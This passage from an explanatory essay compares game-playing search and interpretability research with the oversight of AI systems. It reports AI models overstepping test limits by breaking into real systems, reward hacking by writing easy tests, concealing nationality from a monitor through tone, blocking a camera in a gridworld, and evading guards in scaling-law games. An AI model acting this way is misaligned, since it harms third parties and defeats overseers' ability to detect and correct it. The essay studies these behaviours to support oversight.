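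Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that for γ = 1, a search with N samples is pathological if the exploration constant C is at least √(N³ / (2 ln N)). For 1,000 samples this is about 8,500, which is a very high setting, but in their experiments the problem often appeared at much lower ones. They ran searches of 10 to 100,000 samples on 500 games for each combination of settings, with evaluations that imitated Stockfish's errors. With γ = 1, more search led to worse choices under every setting. With γ = 0.9, this happened mainly when positions had many moves and the search explored widely, and with γ = 0.5 the problem almost disappeared. A similar problem affected minimax, particularly when γ was 0.7 or more.

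Nguyen and Ramanujan found a critical rate above 0.9 in about 40 to 50 percent of the chess positions they sampled. That doesn't make chess pathological, because the rate changes during a chess game but was fixed in the artificial games. They left open whether Monte Carlo tree search gets worse with more search in any real game, and recommended that users plot its performance against the amount of search before relying on it. KataGo generally did better with more search, even against the cyclic attack. The older Leela odds bots got worse with more search for a different reason: they overestimated their opponents.

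### Which mistakes more search would cure

More search works well when the observer would recognise the outcome on reaching it. Wang and colleagues examined six positions in which KataGo lost its loop only three moves after its last chance. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in five of them, and in the sixth it needed between 1 million and 2.5 million. Chinook's loss to Tinsley probably came from the same kind of mistake, although a sixty-ply search was not feasible in 1990.

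When the observer's evaluation is wrong, correcting it by search can take an impractical amount of computation. KataGo would need more than a billion visits in some positions, and Stockfish may have to search all the way to the fifty-move limit. Someone who already knows the right answer can find out whether the observer needs deeper search or better knowledge by giving it more and more search and checking when its choice changes. An observer in the middle of a game doesn't know the answer, and KataGo's 99 percent estimates didn't indicate that the position needed more search.

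Better training might supply the missing knowledge, but it would have to cover attacks that nobody has found yet. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. The bottleneck was finding new attacks, which took 18 times as much computing as the defence in their nine-round experiment. They suggest generating attacks faster, training against a varied population of opponents, and letting the defender keep learning while it is under attack.

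A second observer could help sooner if it made different mistakes from the first. The vision transformer was a poor candidate despite its different design, because it had also learned by playing itself. A club player who knows about loops would be a better candidate. That player would lose every normal game to KataGo, but could point out when KataGo's stones were about to form a loop.

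## Whether the plan can be read from inside the playing network

An observer who lacks both the search depth and the knowledge to work out a plan might still be able to get it from the player. This is easy with Stockfish, which can display the line it calculates as best for both sides. A neural network uses layers of arithmetic to turn a board position into a probability for each move, and any continuation it has computed exists only in its activations, the numbers passed between layers. An observer who could read these would not have to depend on an adviser's honesty or skill at explaining a move in words.

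### Probing and activation patching

Researchers read activations with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict some fact from them, such as where a piece will go. The simplest kind is linear. It has a list of weights w_k for each possible answer k, and it picks the answer with the highest score

w_k · g = Σ_i w_ki g_i

where g is the list of activations. The probe has to be small, or it might learn to solve the puzzle itself. As a check, researchers train the same probe on a network with random weights, or on the board alone, and see how much worse it does.

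An accurate probe shows that the information is there, but the network may not be using it. Activation patching tests for use:

1. The researcher runs the network on a position and records the probability it gives to the best move.
2. The researcher alters a detail, such as one pawn, so that the move is no longer good, and runs the network again.
3. The researcher then reruns the original position, but replaces one part of the activations with the same part from the altered run.

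If the probability of the move drops sharply, the choice depended on information in that part.

### The third ply in Leela's network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used both methods on a network from Leela Chess Zero. They ran it without its tree search, so any look-ahead had to happen inside the network. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so a researcher can examine what it stores on a particular square.

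The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. To find the puzzles that probably require looking ahead, they used a much weaker network and discarded any puzzle in which it gave more than 10 percent probability to one of the solver's moves, since a player might guess such a move. They also required Leela's network to give at least 50 percent to every one of the solver's moves, and the weak network to give at least 50 percent to the opponent's first reply. About 22,500 puzzles were left.

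Given the square where the first move lands, the probe correctly predicted the destination of the third ply, which is the solver's second move, in 92 percent of test puzzles. The same kind of probe was correct in 15 percent on a network with random weights.

For patching, Jenner and colleagues chose alterations that ruined the best move according to Leela's evaluation but hardly affected the weak network's output. They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. They also set to zero some of Leela's attention weights, which control how much information passes from one square to another.

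| What the researchers changed | Fall in log odds | What a probability of 50% would become |
|---|---|---|
| Activations on the third ply's destination, layer 10 | 1.88 on average | 13% |
| Activations on the most influential unrelated square, layer 10 | 0.55 on average | 37% |
| One attention weight, from the third ply's destination to the first's | More than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles | Below 18% |
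| Weights carrying information about what the piece could do after the third ply | At least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles | 18% or less |

The single attention weight is the most striking case. Removing it usually did more damage than removing all 4,095 other weights in its component of the network. These figures measure changes in probability, not how often the network would have played a different move.

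The puzzles are also an unusual sample. In 83 percent of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the solver's first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. In the other puzzles, the effects were generally much weaker.

### Looking ahead or recognising a pattern

A critic replied that the network may only be recognising patterns that span several moves. A player who has seen a certain knight sacrifice many times knows that a rook will give mate afterwards, and can play the sacrifice without working through the moves. A network that did this would also store the rook's destination and play worse if someone erased that information.

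To look for evidence of calculation, the critic gave Leela's network 1,895 composed chess problems with only one winning move. The network chose the right first move in just over half of them. But it solved long mates more often than short ones, even though long mates should be harder to calculate. It estimated its chance of winning at around 40 percent for the mates it solved and around 30 percent for those it missed, whereas a player who had seen the mate would have been nearly certain of winning.

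A co-author of the paper replied that these problems were probably so hard that the network often found the first move by luck. Jenner and colleagues had used the weak network to exclude moves that look natural for other reasons. The co-author agreed that looking ahead may account for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of the network to store knowledge and patterns.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined about 600 puzzles in which the network had no clear preference between two first moves. Disturbing the activations for one line often made the network favour the other, even when the disturbance was at the square of the third ply. This suggests that the network evaluates more than one continuation, but Cruz could not determine whether it was planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

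An observer who can read the planned line from the network may not care how the network produced it. The method matters more when the plan is unlike anything in the network's training. A network that only recognises patterns would have nothing stored about such a plan, so the full engine would have to find it with its tree search. The observer would then do better to inspect the search tree.

### How far ahead the network can be read

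Cruz extended the probes and patches to the fifth and seventh plies. The probe's accuracy fell with distance, and for the seventh ply, the solver's fourth move, it was only slightly better than on a random network. Patching the seventh ply's square also had a small effect. Cruz concluded that this was close to the network's limit. Berliner thought that a chess master has to look at least twice that far ahead once a game.

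The network may also find a plan and then play something else. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed activations from the network's intermediate layers directly to its output stage to see what it would have played at each point. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the solution but the final output was wrong. In 68 percent of these, the network replaced the solution with a quiet move.

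In these "forgotten" puzzles, a probe could still identify the third ply up to 79 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent in puzzles that the network solved. When the researchers adjusted the activations to give the opponent's threats less weight, the network played the solution in 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. A preference for safe play had apparently kept it from choosing the attack.

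An observer using such a probe would get false alarms. With the same selection rules, Sandmann and colleagues found 23,601 solved puzzles. If the probe did as well as reported on both groups, about a quarter of its correct readings would describe an attack that the network did not start. In practice the observer might not get these false alarms, because the probe needs the first move's destination and the network's output would point to a different move. The full engine finds the solution to forgotten puzzles if it searches long enough, so an attack that the network had dropped could still be played.

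### Fifty steps ahead in Sokoban

Much longer plans can be read from a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in search.

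The researchers guessed that the network would store its plan square by square. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes from both ends and sometimes abandoned one that turned out to be blocked.

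To test whether the network followed these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probe's weights to the activations to steer the network toward the long one. Depending on the layer, this worked in 90 to 99 percent of attempts to make the player walk the long route, and in 56 to 81 percent of attempts to make the player push a box along it. Adding random weights worked in at most 34 percent of attempts.

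Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used harder levels. Their probe predicted over 90 percent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. They then changed the activations to alter what each probe predicted, and counted how often the network's behaviour changed to match:

| What the probe predicted | Accuracy (F1 score) | Behaviour changed to match, on average | In the best case |
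|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case measure counts a success if the researchers could get the network to make any alternative move. The probe for the next box was fairly accurate but gave almost no control over what the network did. An observer who relied on it could read a plan correctly from a part of the network that doesn't control its moves.

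This network's planning also showed in its behavior. It sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, although every move lowered its score. When the researchers gave it six extra computation steps before its first move, about 75 percent of the early circles disappeared. An observer could see the circling without a probe, but would learn only that the plan was not ready.

In a later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 of the network's channels without using probes. Each channel holds one number per square, and many marked the squares where a box or the player would later move in a certain direction. Changing these channels controlled the player's direction in 53 percent of cases, compared with 21 percent for the earlier probe, which had also picked up channels that were only correlated with the plan. But the network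 has only 1.3 million parameters, while the Leela network has 109 million, and a person could hardly label every part of a much larger network by hand.

Sokoban is also an easier case than chess. It has no opponent, so a plan can stay fixed for 50 steps.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

All of these researchers decided in advance what to look for. That can work in chess, since McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many close matches between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's activations. But familiar concepts may be hardest to find in the deep layers, where the network selects its move. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for concepts such as control of the centre in another strong chess network. Their probes were up to 85 percent accurate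 in the early layers but typically 50 to 65 percent accurate in the deep ones.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find concepts that people don't have. They took a line that AlphaZero's search preferred and compared it with lines that the search rejected. If z_t⁺ and z_t⁻ are the activations after t plies of the preferred and rejected lines, they looked for a list of weights v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, for which

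v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ at every step t

Such a v stands for something that the preferred line has more of. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if examples of it helped another AI system learn to play similar positions and if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. They then collected positions that illustrated each remaining concept.

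In one of these positions, White's queen and rooks are aimed at Black's weakened king, and most players would continue the attack. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to regroup on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Four leading grandmasters, including world champions, tried to find the best moves before and after studying AlphaZero's moves in example positions. They chose AlphaZero's moves more often afterwards, and their comments showed that they understood its plans. Schut and colleagues say only that the results "suggest an improvement". There were only four players, and because each was compared with their own earlier performance, some of the gain may have come from practice.

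The grandmasters were choosing their own moves in positions they knew contained something to find. Of the observer's four tasks, this is closest to predicting the next move. To recognise the plan during a game, a player would have to notice, without prompting and in time to respond, that an opponent's queen retreat began a regrouping. Learning to play the retreat probably makes it less puzzling when an opponent plays it, but the study did not test this. An experimenter could test it by mixing such retreats with ordinary ones and asking the grandmasters, before and after the lesson, what the opponent intended.

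### Testing for a concealed plan

The published tests are favourable to the observer in several ways. The chess lines are short and mostly forced, so there is one correct continuation to find. The probes learned from known solutions or from what the network later did, and no such examples would exist for a plan that nobody has yet seen carried out. Training also didn't reward any of the networks for hiding what they were doing. If training penalised a network whenever a probe detected its plan, the network might learn to store the plan where that probe couldn't detect it.

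A direct test could use a chess network trained to win by a plan that takes at least 20 plies to pay off, with a penalty each time a probe identifies the plan early. A second network of equal strength would get no such training. The experiment might then run as follows:

1. The experimenter makes the plan impossible by changing a detail of the board that matters only later, and checks that the first network's early moves change. Otherwise it may be finding its wins as it goes along, as Leela did in game 95 against Stockfish.
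2. An observer receives activations from both networks in positions where they play the same move. The observer may train probes on other plans, but not on this one.
3. The observer has to give a warning and name the plan's aim while the opponent still has a saving move.
4. Another observer with the same computing time sees only the board, which shows how much the activations add.
5. The experimenter patches the activations behind each warning to see whether the network's later moves change.

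The second network is needed to measure false alarms. Suppose that one game in 100 contains a concealed plan, and the observer detects 80 percent of these plans but also warns in 5 percent of the other games. Only about one warning in seven would then be correct. The experimenter would choose the concealed plans in this experiment, so even a good result might not carry over to a plan a network finds for itself.

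## Whether the evidence carries over to overseeing AI systems

An overseer of AI systems may be in a better position than the observer of a game. A chess player gains a lot from seeing twenty plies ahead because only legal moves can happen on the board. Someone who runs a company also has to deal with accidents, strangers and missing facts, so a long plan may fail for reasons no calculation would have revealed. Barak and Edelman give the best version of this argument in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*.

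### The case that games mislead

In their 2022 essay, Barak and Edelman, both computer scientists, compare long-range planning to weather forecasting. A sophisticated forecast is much better than a simple one for the next few days, but its advantage shrinks further ahead, until neither is better than a rule of thumb. They expect the same in business and politics. A system far more intelligent than people might then plan much better than they do over a week, but hardly better over a decade.

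A rough calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose each step of a plan goes as expected with probability r, and the plan fails if any step goes wrong. A plan of n steps then succeeds with probability r^n. In a forced line in chess, r is close to 1. If r is 0.9, a five-step plan succeeds 59 percent of the time and a twenty-step plan only 12 percent.

Barak and Edelman also argue that people would not face such a system alone. They would have AI tools with short-term goals, such as writing a program or designing a bridge, where people can test the result when the work is finished. Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. An AI adviser can explain how each decision would improve something measurable, such as market share. An AI chief executive might have a strategy that could be justified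 only by a huge tree of moves and countermoves, as with some queen sacrifices in chess, and the board would have to follow it blindly. Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies would benefit the firm enough to justify that trust.

They also count winning a chess game as a short-term goal, so they could accept that weaker players notice plans too late in every game and still deny that this tells us much about plans lasting years.

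Barak and Edelman's evidence about people is weak. In Swedish army intelligence tests, men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above average. Future doctors scored 1.2 above, although the executives earned three times as much. The two infer that quick information processing matters less for long-range decisions. But companies also choose leaders for their experience and for abilities that the tests did not measure, so the scores don't show how much a more intelligent leader would help.

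Barak and Edelman also thought that long-range planners would be hard to train. If every step can lead to a dead end, the chance of reaching a reward falls exponentially with the number of steps. AlphaZero avoided this problem because chess has few legal moves and a program can reset the board and try again. AI systems have since learned to do much longer tasks. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, describes agents that recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, which would take people weeks. Barak and Edelman could still call this work short-term, since anyone can test the finished program.

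### Replies to the argument

A planner can revise its plan after every step, so it does not need its first plan to work. The Leela odds bots do this when they keep setting problems until a player makes a mistake. The 12 percent figure above therefore applies only to a plan that is never revised. Unpredictability also makes oversight harder, because the overseer can more easily mistake a harmful step for bad luck.

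One reader of the essay pointed out that a system needs only one long plan that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no long plan gives a large advantage. Another doubted that short-term and long-term work separate so neatly. For example, Richard Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture was not obviously useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

A more serious objection is that people may not be able to trust their tools. Suppose a company rewards an AI programmer for how well its software seems to work in the first hour after release. The AI might learn to fake the logs. If the company finds out a month later and penalises it, the AI may learn not to tamper at all, or it may learn only to avoid tampering that the company would discover within a month. In the second case, the company has taught it to look further ahead. But the AI would have to hide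 its tampering extremely well, and a company that loses money through tampering has good reason to look for the cause.

Chess offers some evidence about people who use tools. Barak and Edelman mention that teams of a person and an engine used to beat engines playing alone. But no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the person would add nothing. A person with a modern engine can still hold off any opponent, but only by playing the engine's moves without understanding many of them.

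### How oversight differs from a game

| Feature | In the games | In overseeing an AI system | Easier for the observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Complete and known | The system may find actions that nobody considered | Games |
| Goal | Fixed, with a clear result | Hard to specify fully | Games |
| Turns | One move each | The overseer chooses how often to check | Oversight, if checks are frequent |
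| Stopping and undoing | Against the rules | Often possible | Oversight, unless the harm is permanent |
| What the observer can inspect | Usually only the moves | Actions, and often written reasoning and activations | Oversight |
| Repeated trials | Many, under the same conditions | Many in tests, perhaps only one that matters | Depends on the tests |
| Is the system an opponent? | Usually | Not necessarily | Oversight |

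Two sets of incidents show how an overseer can be wrong about the rules. Both happened in tests of whether Anthropic's Claude models could break into computer systems, and the models ran without their usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when testers told a model it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had left the model connected to the real internet, and it broke into real systems.

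In the other tests, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access and asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network. A chess program can't act outside its game, however badly someone sets it up, but in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and did things that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

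A fixed goal also settles whether a strange move was good. AlphaGo's move 37 looked like a mistake, but the goal was to win, and AlphaGo won. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that when designers can't specify exactly what they want, a strategy nobody understands may be a discovery or may exploit a flaw in how the designers measure success.

The overseer's biggest advantage may be the ability to undo mistakes. If White could take back capturing the pawn in the invented chess position, noticing the danger late would do no harm. Noticing an AI system's mistake late is also harmless if the overseer can restore the files from a backup, but not if the system has already published someone's private data. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), its August assessment of how its models might cause a catastrophe, considers reversible and irreversible threats separately.

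Overseers can usually inspect a record of what a system did, but they have to look in the right place. Anthropic found three of the four break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It had overlooked another batch of transcripts, and found the fourth break-in, from January 2026, only in August. It then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The review found no other incident as serious. Earlier studies found that language-model judges can be too lenient with models similar to themselves, so this result would have been more convincing with a reviewer other than Claude.

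Tests, like games, are easy to repeat, but they reveal only fairly common behaviour. If a model misbehaves in nine runs out of 43, ten runs will show the misbehaviour at least once about 90 percent of the time. If it misbehaves once in 10,000 runs, 43 runs have less than a 0.5 percent chance of showing it. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, which Anthropic lists among the main limitations of its assessment.

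The models that broke into real systems may not have been opponents in the way a chess player is. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the company's own operational security, along with the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models sound more like reckless employees than players who choose moves that a particular observer will misjudge.

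In a short review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from models pursuing unintended goals was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

### Rewarding only what the overseer can foresee

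Even if nobody intends it, training can produce plans that an overseer misjudges. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and training makes the ones that lead to high rewards more likely. If a plan earns a high reward because the overseer misunderstands it, training reinforces that plan. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to remove the incentive for such plans so that the overseer would not have to detect them.

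Ordinary training gives an action credit for every reward that comes after it. In situation s, it favours the action a with the highest value of

r(s, a) + expected later rewards

Their method, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), replaces the later rewards with a forecast:

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The system can still learn a long plan, but each step has to look useful to the overseer at the time.

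For example, suppose a system writes tests for a program and then writes the program, earning up to one point for each. A grader checks whether the tests are correct but not whether they are thorough. The points below are invented.

| | Points for the tests | Points for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Easy tests | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Ordinary training favours easy tests because they lead to more points in total. MONA trains the first step using only the points for the tests, which are the same whether the tests are easy or hard, so the system gains nothing by making them easy.

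Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment like this with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests. Its measured reward went up, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. MONA led to better programs and a lower measured reward with the same grader.

Barak and Edelman had considered almost the same case. They expected that an AI programmer would not write faulty tests to benefit itself later, because its training would reward each task separately. The experiment supports their expectation when tasks are rewarded separately, and shows what can happen when developers reward the whole sequence of tasks.

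In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based only on the rewritten version. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality.

With ordinary training, the model's decisions were better than they could have been without knowing the nationality, yet it almost never received the penalty. It had learned to convey nationality through its tone. When the researchers changed a Welsh applicant to an English one but kept the figures the same, the model described the finances more doubtfully. Changing the nationality did not affect the decisions of a model trained with MONA.

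The penalty probably didn't cause the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid it. They suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject.

The last experiment used longer plans in a small grid world. The system earns a point by pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects this. If the system first pushes one box in front of the camera, it can score twice. With MONA, it pushed in a single box. When the researchers let training count rewards further ahead, the system became more likely to block the camera. When they made the overseer's forecasts less accurate, training had to count rewards further ahead for the system to do the task at all. Even with very inaccurate forecasts, they could find a horizon at which the system did the task well without cheating.

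MONA fails if the overseer's approval depends on what actually happens next. In one version of the loan experiment, approval depended on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the rewritten application. The model learned to influence the copy through its tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. Overseers can still check a plan by playing it forward, as the two-ply chess players did, but rewarding the system for the outcome brings back the incentive that MONA removes.

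Delegating the forecast can cause a similar problem. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who asks a prediction market how well each loan application will turn out. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without telling the overseer that the model was cheating.

The main drawback of MONA is that the system won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues say that a system trained this way would have found it difficult, if not impossible, to learn AlphaGo's move 37. For this reason, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. The method also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing a program that recognises the test questions and returns memorised answers. And a system might still pursue a long plan for reasons unrelated to this training.

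These experiments show that the method can work when the researchers know where cheating is possible. Two of the three involved only two steps, and in the programming experiment the researchers told the model to start out as a bad programmer so that training could improve it. The experiments don't show how much performance a much more capable system would lose.

### How the overseer's chances fall as the gap grows

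*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* treats oversight itself as a game between a guard and a system that is trying to get past it. Both have Elo ratings, and the guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_S − E_G) / 400))

where E_S is the system's rating and E_G is the guard's. Each language model gets one rating for guarding and another for getting past a guard, because it may be better at one than the other.

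In this model, both ratings depend on general ability in the same way. Extra ability makes no difference below some minimum, then raises the rating in a straight line until the player is as good as the game allows. The researchers checked this with a game in which two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a count, and the first to reach 21 wins. Language models wrote programs to play it. Their ratings roughly followed the expected pattern and stopped rising once the programs found the winning method of leaving the count at 1, 6, 11 or 16.

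The researchers then had models play four oversight games and estimated how well a guard would do against a system rated 400 points higher in general ability. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers.

| Game | The guard's task | Which side gains more from greater ability | Guard's estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group of players | Guard | 13.5% |
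| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden harmful behaviour in a program | System | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Guard | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses in the debate game would be right half the time, so 51.7 percent is barely better than chance. The estimates come from lines fitted to the results, not from matches at exactly this gap. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest systems got past the weakest guards only about half the time, so the 10 percent figure probably describes systems stronger than any the researchers tested.

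Stronger models did better in that game because they wrote working backdoors more often. Once they had written one, they were no better than weaker models at hiding it, so the results don't show that a bigger gap in ability makes a backdoor harder to recognise.

The estimates already assume the best number of intermediate guards. A trusted model checks one slightly stronger than itself, which then checks a stronger one, and so on. Every check has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose that the final system is 400 points ahead of the first guard, and that both ratings rise one point for each point of general ability:

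| Checks | Success if equally able players have even chances | Success if the guard has a 400-point advantage at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

Intermediate guards help only when the game favours guarding, and too many make failure more likely. Overseers would do better to start with checks that favour the guard.

Repeating the whole process has a similar effect. If each round had a 10 percent chance of a permanent failure, the chance of having avoided one would fall below half after seven rounds.

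None of the four games measures how far ahead the guard or the system looks. The longest-range one, Wargames, lasted five turns, and another language model decided what happened. The researchers also instructed the models to deceive or escape, and a system that learned this through training might behave differently.

### Results that come with a proof

Some work can be checked without foresight. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check that every step follows from earlier ones.

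The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after confirming four things:

1. Lean's existing statement of the hypothesis is correct, which experts in number theory had checked.
2. The files compile without errors.
3. The theorem they prove is exactly that statement.
4. Several independent checking programs accept every step.

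*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one of those programs took about 28 minutes to check the full proof. The final checks ran on a copy that could not execute any code, in case someone had hidden something malicious in the original files.

People took longer to understand the proof. Two days after its release, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) was a 265-page draft explanation, written with the help of AI, that still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove. A checker can therefore verify a result long before anyone can explain it.

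In principle, a chess player could give the same kind of certificate for a forced win by listing an answer to every possible reply. If each position allowed 35 replies, a win in three moves would need 1,225 lines, and a win in ten moves would need about 79 trillion. Checks and other forcing moves leave fewer replies, so many real lists would be shorter. A mathematical proof avoids this growth because one general statement can cover any number of cases.

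A long-term plan for a company has no such certificate, because nobody can state exactly what would count as success or list everything that might happen. Overseers can still ask for proofs about what a system is able to do. Barak and Edelman suggest that people could use AI tools to prove that far more software is secure against hacking, which would also protect it from human attackers. But a proof holds only if its assumptions are true. A proof that the testers' simulated network was sealed would not have helped if it assumed that nobody had connected the network to the internet.

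### What overseers can do

Developers can avoid rewarding plans they can't evaluate. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA could be worth using despite its drawbacks when even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the developers don't trust their monitoring to catch them. Each step then has to be small enough that the system can't do serious harm in it. They also warn against using a monitor's verdict as a reward in ordinary training, since this can teach a system to avoid detection.

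Overseers can keep situations simple. In the odds matches, people did better when they traded pieces, which left fewer threats to look for. The equivalent for an AI system is to give it fewer tools, less access and tasks with a clear end. After the Mythos 5 incident, the UK AI Security Institute stopped allowing internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. Such limits make a system less useful, and the overseer has to choose the right ones.

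Overseers can't analyse every action in depth, so they have to decide which ones matter. Keren's chess experiment suggests that a few decisions can make most of the difference to the result, but an overseer won't have a full-strength engine to find them. The system's confidence is a poor guide, as KataGo's lost games showed. Whether an action can be undone is a better one, because an overseer can often tell that a deletion or a payment is permanent without knowing its purpose.

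If one action in 100 is irreversible and the overseer spends half the available computing time on those actions, each irreversible action gets 99 times as much as each reversible one. In chess, with 35 moves per position, that would deepen the search by only about one ply, or two with ideal pruning. The extra depth would help against a plan just beyond the search horizon but not against a much deeper one. It may be safer to forbid the most dangerous irreversible actions than to analyse them.

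Using different kinds of observer can catch mistakes that deeper analysis doesn't fix. If two observers each miss 20 percent of harmful plans independently, both will miss only 4 percent, but if they make the same mistakes, the second adds nothing. The cyclic attack on Go programs suggests that a different design is not enough to prevent shared mistakes. Overseers should choose observers with different training and knowledge, and test whether they miss the same plans.

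Outside evaluators can be among the observers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Adding observers also adds false alarms. If two observers each independently flag 5 percent of harmless actions by mistake, nearly 10 percent of harmless actions will need further review.
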